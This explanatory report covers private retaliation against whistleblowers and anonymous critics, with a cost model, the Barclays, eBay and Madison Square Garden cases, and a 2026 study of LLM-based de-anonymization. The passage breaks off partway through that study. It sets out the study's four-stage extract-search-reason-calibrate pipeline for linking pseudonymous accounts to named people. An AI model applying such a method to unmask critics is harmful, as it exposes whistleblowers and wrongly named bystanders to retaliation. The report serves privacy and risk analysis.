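# AI-enabled identification and private retaliation against critics and whistleblowers

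## What retaliation costs and how anonymity protects a critic

Private retaliation occurs when a company, group or individual, rather than a state, punishes someone for criticism or disclosure. Its targets include whistleblowers, who are insiders reporting wrongdoing or danger to a manager, a regulator, a journalist or the public. They also include outsiders, such as a customer who posts a damning review or a blogger who writes about a firm. Many critics of both kinds speak anonymously or under a pseudonym, because anyone who wants to punish a critic first has to find out who the critic is.

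De-anonymization means finding the real person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous text, account or record. Detectives and determined amateurs have long done it by hand, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the same work. A model can read everything an account has posted, note clues to its owner's job, town and interests, search the web for people who fit, and compare the candidates. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran such searches for between $1 and $4 a profile. They attribute the threat more to lower cost than to any skill that a good human investigator lacks. How much the lower cost matters to a particular critic depends on what somebody stands to gain by punishing the critic, how often the search names the right person, and what the punisher stands to lose.

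### The steps and forms of retaliation

Retaliation against an unnamed critic takes four steps. The retaliator identifies the critic, correctly or not, decides whether the match is good enough to act on, punishes that person, and bears the consequences. These may include legal bills, fines and bad press. If the retaliator picked the wrong person, they have also harmed a bystander, and the critic is still talking. When critics sign their names, the first two steps are unnecessary. Anonymity protects a critic only by making those two steps harder, and it does not soften the punishment once the name is out.

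*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the European Union's whistleblower law, lists fifteen forms of retaliation that member states must prohibit. Dismissal comes first, followed by demotion, pay cuts, poor appraisals and bad references. Some forms extend beyond the employer's payroll, such as blacklisting, a formal or informal agreement across an industry that can keep a person from finding work there again. The list includes cancelling a supplier's contract, damaging someone's reputation on social media, and sending an employee for a psychiatric examination. The directive also requires penalties for anyone who brings vexatious lawsuits against a whistleblower. Such a suit, which may allege defamation or disclosure of trade secrets, can drain the defendant's savings even if the court eventually dismisses it.

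Two more forms of retaliation don't require an employer. Exposure means publishing a critic's name, address or workplace so that others can punish them. Harassment can come from the offended party or from a crowd of sympathisers. European law covers these forms only in part, because the European Union defines retaliation as something that happens "in a work-related context". That definition excludes a restaurant owner who hounds an anonymous reviewer, although this is retaliation in the ordinary sense of the word.

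### How often people who report suffer for it

In *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024), the Institute of Business Ethics reports a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries. A quarter knew of conduct in the past year that broke the law or their employer's ethical standards. Of those, 64% raised a concern, and 46% of the people who raised one said they had suffered personal disadvantage or retaliation. That share was 52% among employees aged 18 to 34 and 33% among those 55 and over, even though the younger group was more willing to speak up.

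The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, in *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025), put perceived retaliation in the United States at 49%, based on a 2023 survey of more than 2,800 workers. That was lower than in 2020, and the share of witnesses who reported what they saw also fell, from 71% to 64%. Jaclyn Jaeger reports that the organisation's worldwide survey found a rate of 46% in both years.

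These figures vary considerably with the country and the question asked. Among the 753 British respondents to the Institute's survey, 29% of those who made a report suffered retaliation, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16% of employees and four in ten board members said they had faced retaliation or seen it happen to someone else who reported. All of these figures rely on people's own accounts of why something bad happened, and some will have blamed a report for a poor appraisal that was coming anyway.

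Investigators confirm far fewer cases. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) draws on 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025, many of them through hotlines and web forms that NAVEX sells. Organizations upheld 16% of the retaliation complaints they finished investigating, well below the median of 44% for reports of all kinds. Retaliation complaints also made up only 1.2% of all reports. If about half of the people who report are punished for it, most of them evidently do not complain through the same channel. The 16% gives some indication of a retaliator's chance of being caught by the company's own process, but it is hard to use as a measure of how much retaliation happens, because the accused employer also does the investigating.

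Unsurprisingly, given this background, many reports are anonymous. At the median organization in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports were anonymous, as were 71% of those made through a web form. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, reports 56% for its own cases. The NAVEX median is higher than the share across all reports combined, because the largest employers tend to have lower rates. In the combined data, no type of complaint was anonymous more than 54% of the time.

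Anonymous reports are upheld less often than named ones, at 34% versus 50% in the median organization. Part of the gap is probably due to questions that investigators could not ask, since only 31% of anonymous reporters at the median organization ever logged back in to follow up. Many employees also have limited options for reporting. Only 61% of those in the Institute of Business Ethics' survey said that their employer offered a confidential way to report. A confidential channel also protects a reporter less than an anonymous one, because someone knows the reporter's name and has to keep it secret.

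### Pseudonyms and practical obscurity

A pseudonymous account is an online account that its owner runs under a lasting name other than their real one. Readers can learn to trust the account and ask its owner questions, which they can't do with a one-off anonymous tip. But over the years the account also gathers small disclosures, such as a mention of the weather, a complaint about a commute, or an opinion on obscure software. The combination of these details may fit only one person, even though each fits thousands.

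Most such accounts have stayed safe because nobody took the trouble to combine the clues. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, meaning that the information is not secret but takes too much work to find or put together. The phrase comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a man named Charles Medico, and the bureau refused. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, one of the parties to the case, the Court sided with the FBI because the facts in the record, though they might be available elsewhere, such as in police blotters, were still "practically obscure", and Medico had a privacy interest in keeping them that way.

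Hartzog and Selinger (2013), in *Obscurity*, extended the idea to the internet. They argue that information that is hard to obtain or understand is to some degree safe, because the effort deters all but the most committed searchers. They place most online communication somewhere between completely hidden and totally obvious. Pseudonyms, privacy settings and invisibility to search engines push it towards the hidden end. Their example was a newspaper that published a map of local gun owners. Every entry came from public records, but until then anyone curious about a neighbour had to dig out the record. Hartzog and Stutzman (2021), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, go further and say that obscurity may be the main protection people have for their privacy online.

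Lermen and colleagues define practical obscurity as the assumption that de-anonymization is possible in theory but too costly to carry out broadly. If obscurity depends on effort in this way, anything that removes the effort also removes the protection, even when no record becomes more public.

### When a match is good enough

A search can also fail by naming the wrong person. The risk depends partly on the size of the candidate pool, which is the set of people among whom the searcher looks for a match. If the pool contains the author and one other person, a random guess is right half the time. If it contains the author and 9,999 others, a random guess is right once in ten thousand times. An employer who knows that a leaked memo went to thirty people starts with a pool of thirty, while a company that wants to know who runs a hostile account on a public forum may start with most of a country.

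A well-designed search can abstain, meaning it returns no name, when the evidence is weak. Precision is the share of returned names that are right, and recall is the share of people who could be found whom the search names correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search covers 100 pseudonymous accounts whose owners are all in the candidate pool. It returns 50 names, 45 of them right, and abstains on the other 50 accounts, so its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. Demanding stronger evidence before returning a name generally raises precision and lowers recall.

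Precision also depends on whether each account's owner is in the pool. If the search also covers 900 other accounts whose owners are not in the pool, and it wrongly names somebody for one in twenty of them, it returns 45 more wrong names. It now returns 95 names, of which 45 are right, so its precision falls from 90% to 47% even though its results for the original 100 accounts are unchanged.

### A cost model

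These quantities fit into one line of arithmetic for a retaliator who cares only about their own gains and losses:

Net gain = n × [q×B − (1 − q)×W − K] − c

Here c is the cost of the search, n is the chance that it returns a name, and q is its precision, the chance that a returned name is correct. B is what the retaliator gains by punishing the right person, for example by silencing them or frightening their colleagues, and W is what the retaliator loses by punishing the wrong one. K is the cost of punishing anyone, whether or not they are the right person, and it includes the penalty for retaliation multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. About 150 countries have some legal protection for whistleblowers, according to Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026), but the expected penalty stays small where enforcement is weak.

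The bracket is the expected value of acting on one returned name. It is multiplied by n because the retaliator gets a name only some of the time. The retaliator pays for the search every time.

In an invented example, punishing the right critic is worth $10,000 to a company, punishing the wrong person costs it $20,000, and carrying out either punishment costs $2,000. The search returns a name half the time (n = 0.5), and that name is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9). The bracket comes to $9,000 − $2,000 − $2,000 = $5,000, and half of that is $2,500, so the search is worth up to $2,500 to the company. If the search costs $10,000, a plausible bill for an investigator's time, the company would expect to lose $7,500 and so leaves the critic alone. If it costs $4, the company would expect to gain $2,496.

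A critic who signs the complaint is worse off than either, because the company does not have to search for the critic and cannot retaliate against the wrong person. Its net gain is therefore B − K, or $8,000, and K is the only term in the formula that protects this critic.

The price of the search is irrelevant if the names are not good enough. Setting the bracket to zero gives the lowest precision at which punishing pays:

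q = (W + K) / (B + W)

With the invented figures, the threshold is 22,000 / 30,000, or about 0.73. Below that, the company should not act on a name even if the search were free. For somebody who loses nothing by retaliating against the wrong person, W is zero and the threshold drops to K / B, which is 0.2. The table shows the value of acting on one name for both kinds of retaliator.

| Precision | Wrong target costs $20,000 | Wrong target costs nothing |
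|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −$14,500 | $500 |
| 0.5 | −$7,000 | $3,000 |
| 0.7 | −$1,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.8 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 0.9 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 0.99 | $7,700 | $7,900 |

The right-hand column fits an anonymous harasser better than a company with a legal department. Such a person has little need for AI when there are few suspects. A blind guess among four people has a precision of 0.25, which is still high enough to make retaliation worthwhile for the harasser.

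### What a cheaper and better search changes

A fall in c makes it worthwhile to pursue less valuable targets. With the other invented figures unchanged, B, the value of the critic's silence, must be about $26,700 to justify a $10,000 search, but only about $4,450 to justify a $4 search. Cheaper searches can also be run in bulk. Looking for the owners of 1,000 hostile accounts would cost $4,000 instead of $10 million, so a company that would once have investigated a single damaging leaker could now try to identify everyone who posts hostile comments about it.

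A reader commenting on *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, drew the same distinction. The reader suggested that high-value targets already had to watch what they revealed, and that the situation has changed for people who never thought themselves worth the effort of identifying. That seems right, but once the search costs a few dollars, making it cheaper has almost no further effect. Even if the search were free, retaliation would be worthwhile only if the critic's silence were worth at least about $4,440 to the retaliator. The minor critic's remaining protection is W and K, the retaliator's fear of targeting the wrong person and of the consequences of targeting anyone.

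Raising q can make it worthwhile for a company to act on a name. At a precision of 0.6, the company in the example would lose an average of $4,000 on every name it acted on, so the search is worthless to it. At 0.9, it gains an average of $5,000 a name. A search that abstains when unsure helps most the retaliators with the most to lose from a mistake. Suppose a stricter version of the search returns a name only 30% of the time but is right 99% of the time when it does. For a company that loses $20,000 on a mistake, the stricter search is worth slightly less than the looser one, $2,310 a search against $2,500. For a company that would lose $100,000, perhaps because a wrongly dismissed employee would sue, the looser search is worthless and the stricter one is worth about $2,070.

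In practice, a retaliator acts on the precision they believe the search has, and no court checks the match first. A company that believes a tool is right nine times in ten, when it is right six times in ten, will retaliate and lose money on average. Four in ten of the people it punishes will have had nothing to do with the criticism, and their losses enter the formula only to the extent that they can make the company pay for them.

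## Three company campaigns before language models: Barclays, eBay and Madison Square Garden

Companies searched for their critics long before language models could help. Barclays, eBay and Madison Square Garden all pursued people who had caused them trouble, and regulators, prosecutors and judges later documented much of what happened. The terms of the cost model can therefore be compared with real sums, and a different term was decisive in each case.

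### Barclays: a search that found no name

On 21 June 2016 a director of Barclays, the British bank, received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to represent a long-term shareholder and complained about the hiring of a senior executive. The complaint also concerned Jes Staley, who had become chief executive the previous December and had worked with the man at an earlier employer. Three days later the bank's New York office received a second letter with similar complaints, from people who described themselves as Barclays employees. The compliance department opened a whistleblowing case on each letter.

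The fullest account of what Staley did next is in the *Final Notice* (2018), the penalty decision of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks. Staley believed that the first letter was malicious and came from a former colleague outside Barclays. He feared a campaign that would make it harder to recruit senior people from rivals. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to identify the author. At a meeting the next day with the general counsel and the heads of compliance and human resources, he was told that the letters might count as whistleblowing and that he should leave the authors alone. He accepted the advice, and the security staff stood down.

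On 8 July the compliance department told Staley by telephone that the allegations looked unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. He did not ask whether he was right, although the whistleblowing team had told his office the opposite a day earlier. On 11 July he told the security department that he had clearance to resume.

The security staff asked human resources for the letter more than once and never received it, so they worked from the envelope. They sent it to a Barclays employee in the United States, and on 27 July that employee's contacts supplied the date, time, place and price of the postage. The security staff then tried to get video of the purchase. On 3 August the security department told Staley that it could not obtain the footage and had not identified the author. He asked whether the bank could at least reply to the letter,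 and two days later learned that it could not.

The British regulator does not explain how a bank employee obtained postal records. Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, explains it from the findings of the New York State Department of Financial Services. A Barclays cybersecurity analyst had enlisted a postal inspector, an investigator in the criminal branch of the US Postal Service. The inspector was told that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved possible crime, although it was a complaint about a hire. The two regulators also differ on how far Staley went. The PRA accepted that he left whoever wrote the second letter alone because he saw that it might be whistleblowing. New York's regulator alleged that he tried to identify whoever wrote each of the two letters, as Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried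 to Find Whistleblower* (2018) also records.

In the cost model, *n* (the chance that the search returns a name) decided this case. The search returned no name, so Barclays had nobody to punish, and the formula reduces to a loss of *c*, the cost of searching. The postage purchase is an example of practical obscurity. The transaction left a record, and someone with the right connections could get part of it, but not the part that showed the buyer's face.

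The regulators still penalised the attempt. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices the behaviour of financial firms, each based Staley's fine on 10% of a year's income. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) gives his income as about £4.59 million, so each fine started at £458,900, and each regulator took off 30% because he settled early. He paid £642,430 in all, and Barclays clawed back a further £500,000 of his bonus, according to Hamblin. In December 2018 Barclays (2018) announced that it would pay New York $15 million for failings in its whistleblowing programme, and that every regulatory investigation into the affair had ended.

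Neither British regulator treated the matter as dishonesty. They found a lack of due skill, care and diligence, and no personal gain. The PRA placed the breach at the lower end of seriousness, although it added that a successful search might have deterred future whistleblowers. The regulators also required Barclays to report to them every year until the end of 2020 on its whistleblowing cases, including any in which it had tried to identify an anonymous reporter. (The FCA's later ban on Staley, which a tribunal upheld and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) put into effect, concerned a different letter.)

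The cost model counts a legal penalty in *K*, which a retaliator pays only after acting on a name. But Staley and Barclays paid penalties without ever learning a name. Where the law punishes the search itself, the model should count the expected penalty in *c*, and that penalty can be much larger than the cost of staff time.

The chance of paying such a penalty depends on who knows about the search. Staley's request passed through his own office, the security department, an employee in America and a postal inspector, after three senior colleagues had advised him against it. Barclays' board learned of it within months. A chief executive who could put the text of a letter into a language model would need none of these people. This would probably lower *c* in two ways, by reducing the labour and by removing the witnesses.

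### eBay: a couple with public names and a critic without one

Ina and David Steiner, a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts, founded EcommerceBytes, a news site that has covered eBay and its competitors since 1999. She edited and reported, and he was the publisher. Their names were on the site, so anyone at eBay could see who was behind the articles.

eBay's executives also resented an anonymous account, known among other names as Fidomaster, that mocked the company and its chief executive on Twitter. The same security department went after both targets in the same months of 2019, which makes the affair an unusually good comparison of a critic with a known name and one without.

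The main source on eBay is the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the company, signed in January 2024. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but do not pursue them while the company keeps to certain terms. eBay accepted the attached statement of facts as true.

#### The search for Fidomaster

In February 2019 a communications employee asked the security department to look into the Fidomaster account. An internal intelligence unit wrote a report in March, which concluded that Fidomaster was an anonymous Twitter user who posted negative things about eBay. The report also linked the account to Ina Steiner because, it said, the two communicated about the company. Jim Baugh, the senior director of safety and security, later used a Twitter account under an alias to try to trick Fidomaster into revealing who he was. In August Baugh told the chief executive,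 "Sorry I have not found him yet". eBay also tried and failed to have the account closed.

Baugh had already made his own identification, telling the chief communications officer on 1 August that Fidomaster was David Steiner or a close associate of the couple. eBay has since admitted that this statement was false. In the cost model, this is a match with very low precision, and there is no record of anyone above Baugh questioning it. He had little to lose by being wrong, since eBay wanted to punish the Steiners whether or not they were connected to Fidomaster.

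The department's last plan was to get the Steiners to help identify Fidomaster. Four of the staff made the plan on 6 August, according to the government's sentencing memorandum for Philip Cooke, one of the security managers (United States, 2021). They would send Ina Steiner increasingly hostile messages from invented accounts and finally publish the couple's home address. Cooke's colleague Brian Gilbert, also a retired police captain, would then call on behalf of eBay and offer to help, in the hope that the grateful couple would help eBay in return. Prosecutors called this the "White Knight Strategy". Gilbert called on 21 August, and the Steiners referred him to the police.

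So part of what looks like punishment was also a very costly search, and it failed. Judging by eBay's admissions, a department that Baugh's lawyers described as having more than 300 people in 95 locations did not correctly identify who ran one Twitter account.

Baugh's lawyers, Fick and Marx (2022), wrote *Defendant Jim Baugh's Sentencing Memorandum* to win him a shorter sentence. In it they presented Fidomaster as a security risk as well as a nuisance, pointing to a post that asked for the chief executive's holiday address and another that showed the eBay logo spattered with blood. They also wrote that the other executives turned to Baugh because eBay's general counsel had told them lawsuits and warning letters would not work. In Cooke's case, prosecutors answered a similar claim by noting that the messages Baugh passed round were about criticism of eBay, not threats.

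#### The campaign against the Steiners

In June 2019 a public relations consultant suggested two less drastic options, promoting friendly articles to push EcommerceBytes down the search results or closing the couple's eBay accounts for breaching the terms of use. eBay did neither. On 1 August, after Ina Steiner wrote about an eBay lawsuit against Amazon, the chief executive texted the communications chief, suggesting that this was the moment if they were ever going to "take her down". The communications chief passed the message on to Baugh and within a week told him, "I want to see ashes."

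Six eBay employees and a contractor working as an intelligence analyst carried out the campaign that followed. They sent live insects, a funeral wreath, a pig mask and a book about surviving the death of a spouse to the Steiners' home. They had pornography in David Steiner's name delivered to the neighbours, and advertised sexual encounters at the couple's address. Baugh and two others flew to Boston, tried to put a GPS tracker on the couple's car, which was locked in the garage, and followed David Steiner around town.

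Prosecutors did not publish a total cost for the campaign. Cooke's salary was $185,000 a year, and most of the team did this work instead of their normal jobs. Other expenses included flights, rented cars, rooms at a Ritz-Carlton and prepaid cards that staff bought with cash. The amount was trivial for a company of eBay's size, and none of it went toward identifying the Steiners.

The couple noticed that they were being followed and called the police, who traced a rental car to the team's hotel. Members of the team then lied to the police and to eBay's own investigators, and deleted messages from their phones. eBay dismissed Baugh and several others in September 2019, but the deletions protected Cooke for a while. He kept his job, moved up to his supervisor's post and received a $20,000 rise. eBay fired him in 2020, after prosecutors revealed the messages he had exchanged with the others.

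#### Who paid

All seven pleaded guilty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign* lists most of the sentences. Baugh received 57 months in prison, nearly twice the 30 his lawyers had asked for. Three others received 24, 18 and 12 months, and two received a year of home confinement. Gilbert, the last to be sentenced, received time served, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-eBay Security Manager Gets Time Served in Cyberstalking Case* (2024).

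eBay itself faced six felony charges, covering stalking, witness tampering and obstruction of justice. It paid $3 million, the most that the law allowed for those counts, and agreed to three years under an independent compliance monitor. The agreement therefore runs until at least January 2027. The chief executive, Devin Wenig, had left in 2019 with severance of more than $40 million, over thirteen times the company's fine. Baugh was the most senior employee whom prosecutors charged.

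The civil case, which the Steiners brought in 2021, cost far more. The parties reached a tentative settlement in February 2026 but could not complete it, and in June the couple asked the judge to reopen the case (Fortune, 2026). They reached a new settlement in July. *eBay and Execs Settle Cyberstalking Case for $55.7 Million* (2026), from the couple's lawyers at Scalli Murphy Law, gives the breakdown. The Steiners receive $48.7 million, of which eBay pays $46.15 million, Wenig $2 million, the former executive Wendy Jones $500,000 and the former communications chief Steve Wymer $50,000. eBay gives another $6 million to charities and Wenig $1 million. The remaining employees settled separately. The settlement has no confidentiality clause and required eBay to make a public statement, which the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker quotes as calling the couple's treatment "wrong, reprehensible".

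The Steiners had signed their work, so eBay's net gain was *B* − *K*, the value of silencing them minus the cost of punishing them. The fine, settlement and donations brought *K* to $55.15 million for the company, before legal fees and the monitor. Silencing a trade newsletter is unlikely to have been worth that much to eBay.

The people who started the campaign presumably had a far smaller figure in mind. The security team used prepaid cards, overseas email accounts and false identities, and evidently did not expect to be caught. If they had put the chance at one in fifty, the expected penalty would have been about $1.1 million. Even while the police were investigating, Baugh wrote to the communications chief that they had no case.

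The cost model also treats the retaliator as a single person, but a company is made up of many. Wenig's settlement payments total $3 million, less than a tenth of his severance, and the people sentenced to prison worked several levels below him. An executive who lets a subordinate choose the method gets much of *B* and risks only part of *K*. Fick and Marx made this argument on Baugh's behalf, and warned that a severe sentence for him alone would lead executives to expect their security staff to bear the criminal risk. They had an obvious motive, but the sums largely support their argument.

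Language models would have changed little for the Steiners, whose only protection was *K*. Fidomaster was protected because the search failed. Lermen and colleagues' method works on accounts with a long public history of posts, and eBay would have had good reason to spend a few dollars on it.

### Madison Square Garden: face recognition at the door

Madison Square Garden Entertainment runs Madison Square Garden, Radio City Music Hall and the Beacon Theatre in New York. In the summer of 2022 it began writing to law firms that were suing it on behalf of clients, telling them that their lawyers could not attend events at its venues until the litigation ended. The ban covered every lawyer at those firms, even those who had nothing to do with the case. This stretches the definition of private retaliation, since the company was punishing people for their colleagues' lawsuits rather than for anything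 they had said. But lawsuits are one of the main ways complaints against a company become public, and pressure on lawyers discourages them from suing.

A ban on thousands of people would once have been nearly impossible to enforce, because no guard could memorise that many faces. But the company already had face recognition cameras at its entrances, which it described as a security measure. Such a system turns each face into a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every face on a watch list, and alerts a guard if two are similar enough. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that the company had filled part of its list with portraits from the law firms' websites.

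In the best-known case, Kelly Conlon, a lawyer from New Jersey, went to Radio City with her daughter's Girl Scout troop around Thanksgiving 2022. Guards stopped her in the lobby and asked for identification, and she had to wait outside while the others watched the Christmas show. Her firm was suing a restaurant business connected with the company, but she did not practise law in New York and had not worked on the case.

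The identity check matters because a company relying on the system alone could turn away more strangers than lawyers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 people come to an event and 20 of them are on the list. The system spots 18 of those 20 but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other visitors. That makes about 20 false alarms, so fewer than half of the alerts are right. A guard can check a driving licence in a minute, which raises the share of people correctly excluded to almost 100%. Someone who has matched an anonymous letter to a suspect has no comparable check, because no identity document proves who wrote it.

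The technology let the company recognise each lawyer at the moment of punishment, at a cost per head close to zero. The company could already find out whom to target, because the firms' names were on the court papers and their lawyers' names were on the web. Excluding one junior lawyer from one concert is worth far less to an arena than an investigator's fee, but excluding every lawyer at every opposing firm could add up to a real deterrent. The low value of *c* was the deciding factor because it made a whole class of people worth punishing.

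Letitia James, New York's attorney general, wrote to Madison Square Garden in January 2023 and asked it to justify the policy, which she said affected about 90 law firms and thousands of lawyers. She warned that the policy might break civil rights law and discourage lawyers from taking on cases such as sexual harassment claims. She also warned that face recognition may misidentify women and people of colour more often than others. The company replied publicly that the policy was lawful. It had earlier defended the policy by saying that litigation creates an adversarial atmosphere.

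The courts gave the lawyers little help. One barred firm relied on a 1941 New York law, passed after theatre owners shut out critics whose reviews they disliked. The law requires theatres, music halls and concert halls to admit adults with valid tickets, but it does not cover sports. In November 2022 a trial judge, Lyle Frank, ordered the company to admit the firm's lawyers to concerts and shows if they had tickets, but allowed it to refuse to sell them any. An appeals court reversed that order in March 2023 because the legislature had already set the remedy, a penalty of $100 to $500 payable to the person turned away.

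A separate group of plaintiffs sued in federal court under a New York City law that forbids businesses to sell biometric data, such as face scans, or otherwise profit from its exchange. Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the claim in May 2024. He found that the company's use of the scans to keep opponents out, however objectionable, did not amount to profiting from a transaction in them.

At $500 a person, *K* is small for a company that sells out arenas, and few lawyers would go to court for that sum. *W*, the cost of a mistake, is also small, because the guard's check catches most errors and the ban deliberately covered lawyers who had nothing to do with the lawsuits.

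The table compares the three cases, with eBay's two targets in separate rows.

| Case | Cost of the search | Did it succeed? | Punishment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, 2016 | Staff time and a misled postal inspector; no published total | No | None | £642,430 in fines and a £500,000 bonus clawback for Staley; $15 million for the bank |
| eBay and the Steiners, 2019 | Nothing, as their names were public | Not needed | Threats, disturbing deliveries, publication of their address, surveillance | Seven convictions; $3 million fine; $55.7 million civil settlement |
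| eBay and Fidomaster, 2019 | Staff time, a decoy account and part of the campaign against the Steiners | No | None; eBay failed to get the account closed | None separate from the above |
| Madison Square Garden, from 2022 | Close to zero per person, using cameras already in place | Yes, at the door | Exclusion from venues | Injunction reversed in 2023 and federal claim dismissed in 2024; state law allows $100 to $500 per person |

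## The 2026 experiment that linked pseudonymous accounts to named people

eBay's security department spent months on one Twitter account and blamed the wrong person. In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues, most of them at the university ETH Zurich, published the experiments behind the price of $1 to $4 a profile. They measured how often language models could find the person behind an account, how often the models named somebody else, and how both rates changed as the number of possible people grew. Together with the price, these rates supply *n*, *q* and *c* in the cost model.

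### Matching people before language models

Researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can single out one person. Latanya Sweeney showed that the combination of ZIP code, date of birth and gender is unique for 87% of Americans. But identifying people in large numbers required either a table of data with the same columns for everyone or a skilled investigator with time to read.

The classic example is Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov's 2008 study of the Netflix Prize. Netflix had released customers' film ratings, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compared the ratings and dates that two records gave for the same films, with more weight on obscure films, and returned a match only when the best candidate scored well above the next.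 In the version that Lermen and colleagues adapted, a trait shared by *c* people has a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so a trait shared by ten people counts for almost four times as much as one shared by 10,000.

Language models can do somewhat better than this method even on tables. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the Netflix matching with pools of 1,000 customers. The searcher knew only a few films per target, and some of the ratings and dates were slightly wrong. With two films known, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right customer 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method, depending on its settings. With eight films known, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

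The models' larger advantage is that they can read ordinary prose. The older method needs data in columns, so it can't use a forum comment about a bad commute. Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from clues in their posts. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues describe AutoProfiler, a system they built to collect such details from pseudonymous accounts. According to Lermen and colleagues, it got 85% to 92% of the details right, but its developers still had to search LinkedIn by hand to identify the person behind each profile. Lermen and colleagues automated that step.

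### The four stages

Their method has four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In the extract stage, a language model reads an account's posts and writes a short profile of the owner, including their job, town, hobbies and details they let slip. It does the same for every candidate. These profiles take the place of the Netflix table.

The search stage narrows thousands of candidates to a shortlist. A program turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest to the target's. This is fast but imprecise. In one test on Reddit, the right account ranked first about 60% of the time and in the top fifteen about 80% of the time.

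In the reason stage, a language model compared the shortlisted candidates with the target and picked the best match. In some tests it could also reject them all, and a more capable model then checked its choice. The Netflix method could only return the closest record.

The calibrate stage determines when to abstain from naming a match. The model can give each match a confidence score, and the searcher discards those below a chosen cutoff. Alternatively, a model can compare the proposed matches two at a time to rank them from most to least plausible. This second method needs a large batch of targets, so it would suit a company working through thousands of accounts better than one trying to identify a single critic.

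### Searching the open web

In the simplest test, Lermen and colleagues gave the whole job of identifying people to an agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps by itself. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose account pages linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the correct answers were known. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles, web addresses and anything else that would lead straight to the owner. The agent then used the summary to search the web for the person.

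It named 226 of the 338 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86, which leaves one user unaccounted for. Precision was therefore 90% (226/251) and recall was 67% (226/338).

Searching for all 338 users at $1 to $4 each would cost $338 to $1,352, or about $1.50 to $6 for each of the 226 correct names. The agent's output does not distinguish the correct names from the 25 wrong ones, and this estimate excludes the cost of doing so.

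In the cost model, *n* is 251/338, or about 0.74, and *q* is 0.90. With these values, the invented company would expect to make about $3,700 per search.

Each correct identification costs more when people reveal less. Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn profiles on a software careers forum to get advice on their CVs. It named nine correctly and one wrongly, and abstained on 26, at a cost of $4 to $16 per correct name. The researchers think it identified so few because many of these users wrote about software jobs in general terms, without naming employers or projects. Among 25 academics on Reddit, the agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly, so only 72% of the names it gave were correct.

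The researchers did not try to identify anyone who was really using a pseudonym on Hacker News or Reddit. Their only test on people whose names they did not already know used anonymized interviews with scientists.

### From a staff list to a hidden account

The agent started with an account and looked for its owner, whereas Lermen and colleagues ran the four-stage method starting with a named person's LinkedIn profile to look for that person's Hacker News account.

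This direction suits an employer, which already has half of the data. Its personnel files record each employee's job history, education and location, much as a LinkedIn profile does, and anyone can read the accounts on a public forum. The employer also doesn't need a hostile post to start from, so it could run the search on its whole staff before anyone had complained and keep the results.

The test used 987 LinkedIn profiles and a pool of about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts. With the cutoff set so that 99% of the returned matches were correct, the method found the accounts of 45.1% of the people. The Netflix method, adapted to compare 332 traits such as employers, schools and programming languages, found 0.1%. The search stage alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from using a model to reason about the shortlist.

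At 90% precision the method found 54.2% of the accounts, only nine percentage points more than at 99%. A retaliator who fears targeting the wrong person therefore loses little by using the 99% setting.

The 45.1% figure is less certain than it looks. It corresponds to about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones, so one or two wrong matches made with high confidence can change it substantially. In a separate analysis of how results change with pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same pool and the same precision.

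That analysis also shows how slowly the method degrades. At 90% precision it found 68.3% of the people when the pool held 1,000 accounts and 55.2% when it held 89,000. The researchers fitted a straight line to these and other pool sizes:

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

The line falls about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in N, the number of accounts in the pool. It gives 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million, although nobody has run the method on a pool of either size.

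### The Reddit tests

Few people publicly link their accounts, so Lermen and colleagues built larger tests by splitting Reddit accounts in two and checking whether the method could match the halves.

One test used 9,781 people who had posted in 2024 both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The method saw only each person's opinions on films, with titles, dates and ratings that a model estimated from the tone of the comments. At 90% precision it rejoined 8.5% of the accounts. That average conceals a steep rise with the number of films a person had discussed in both places:

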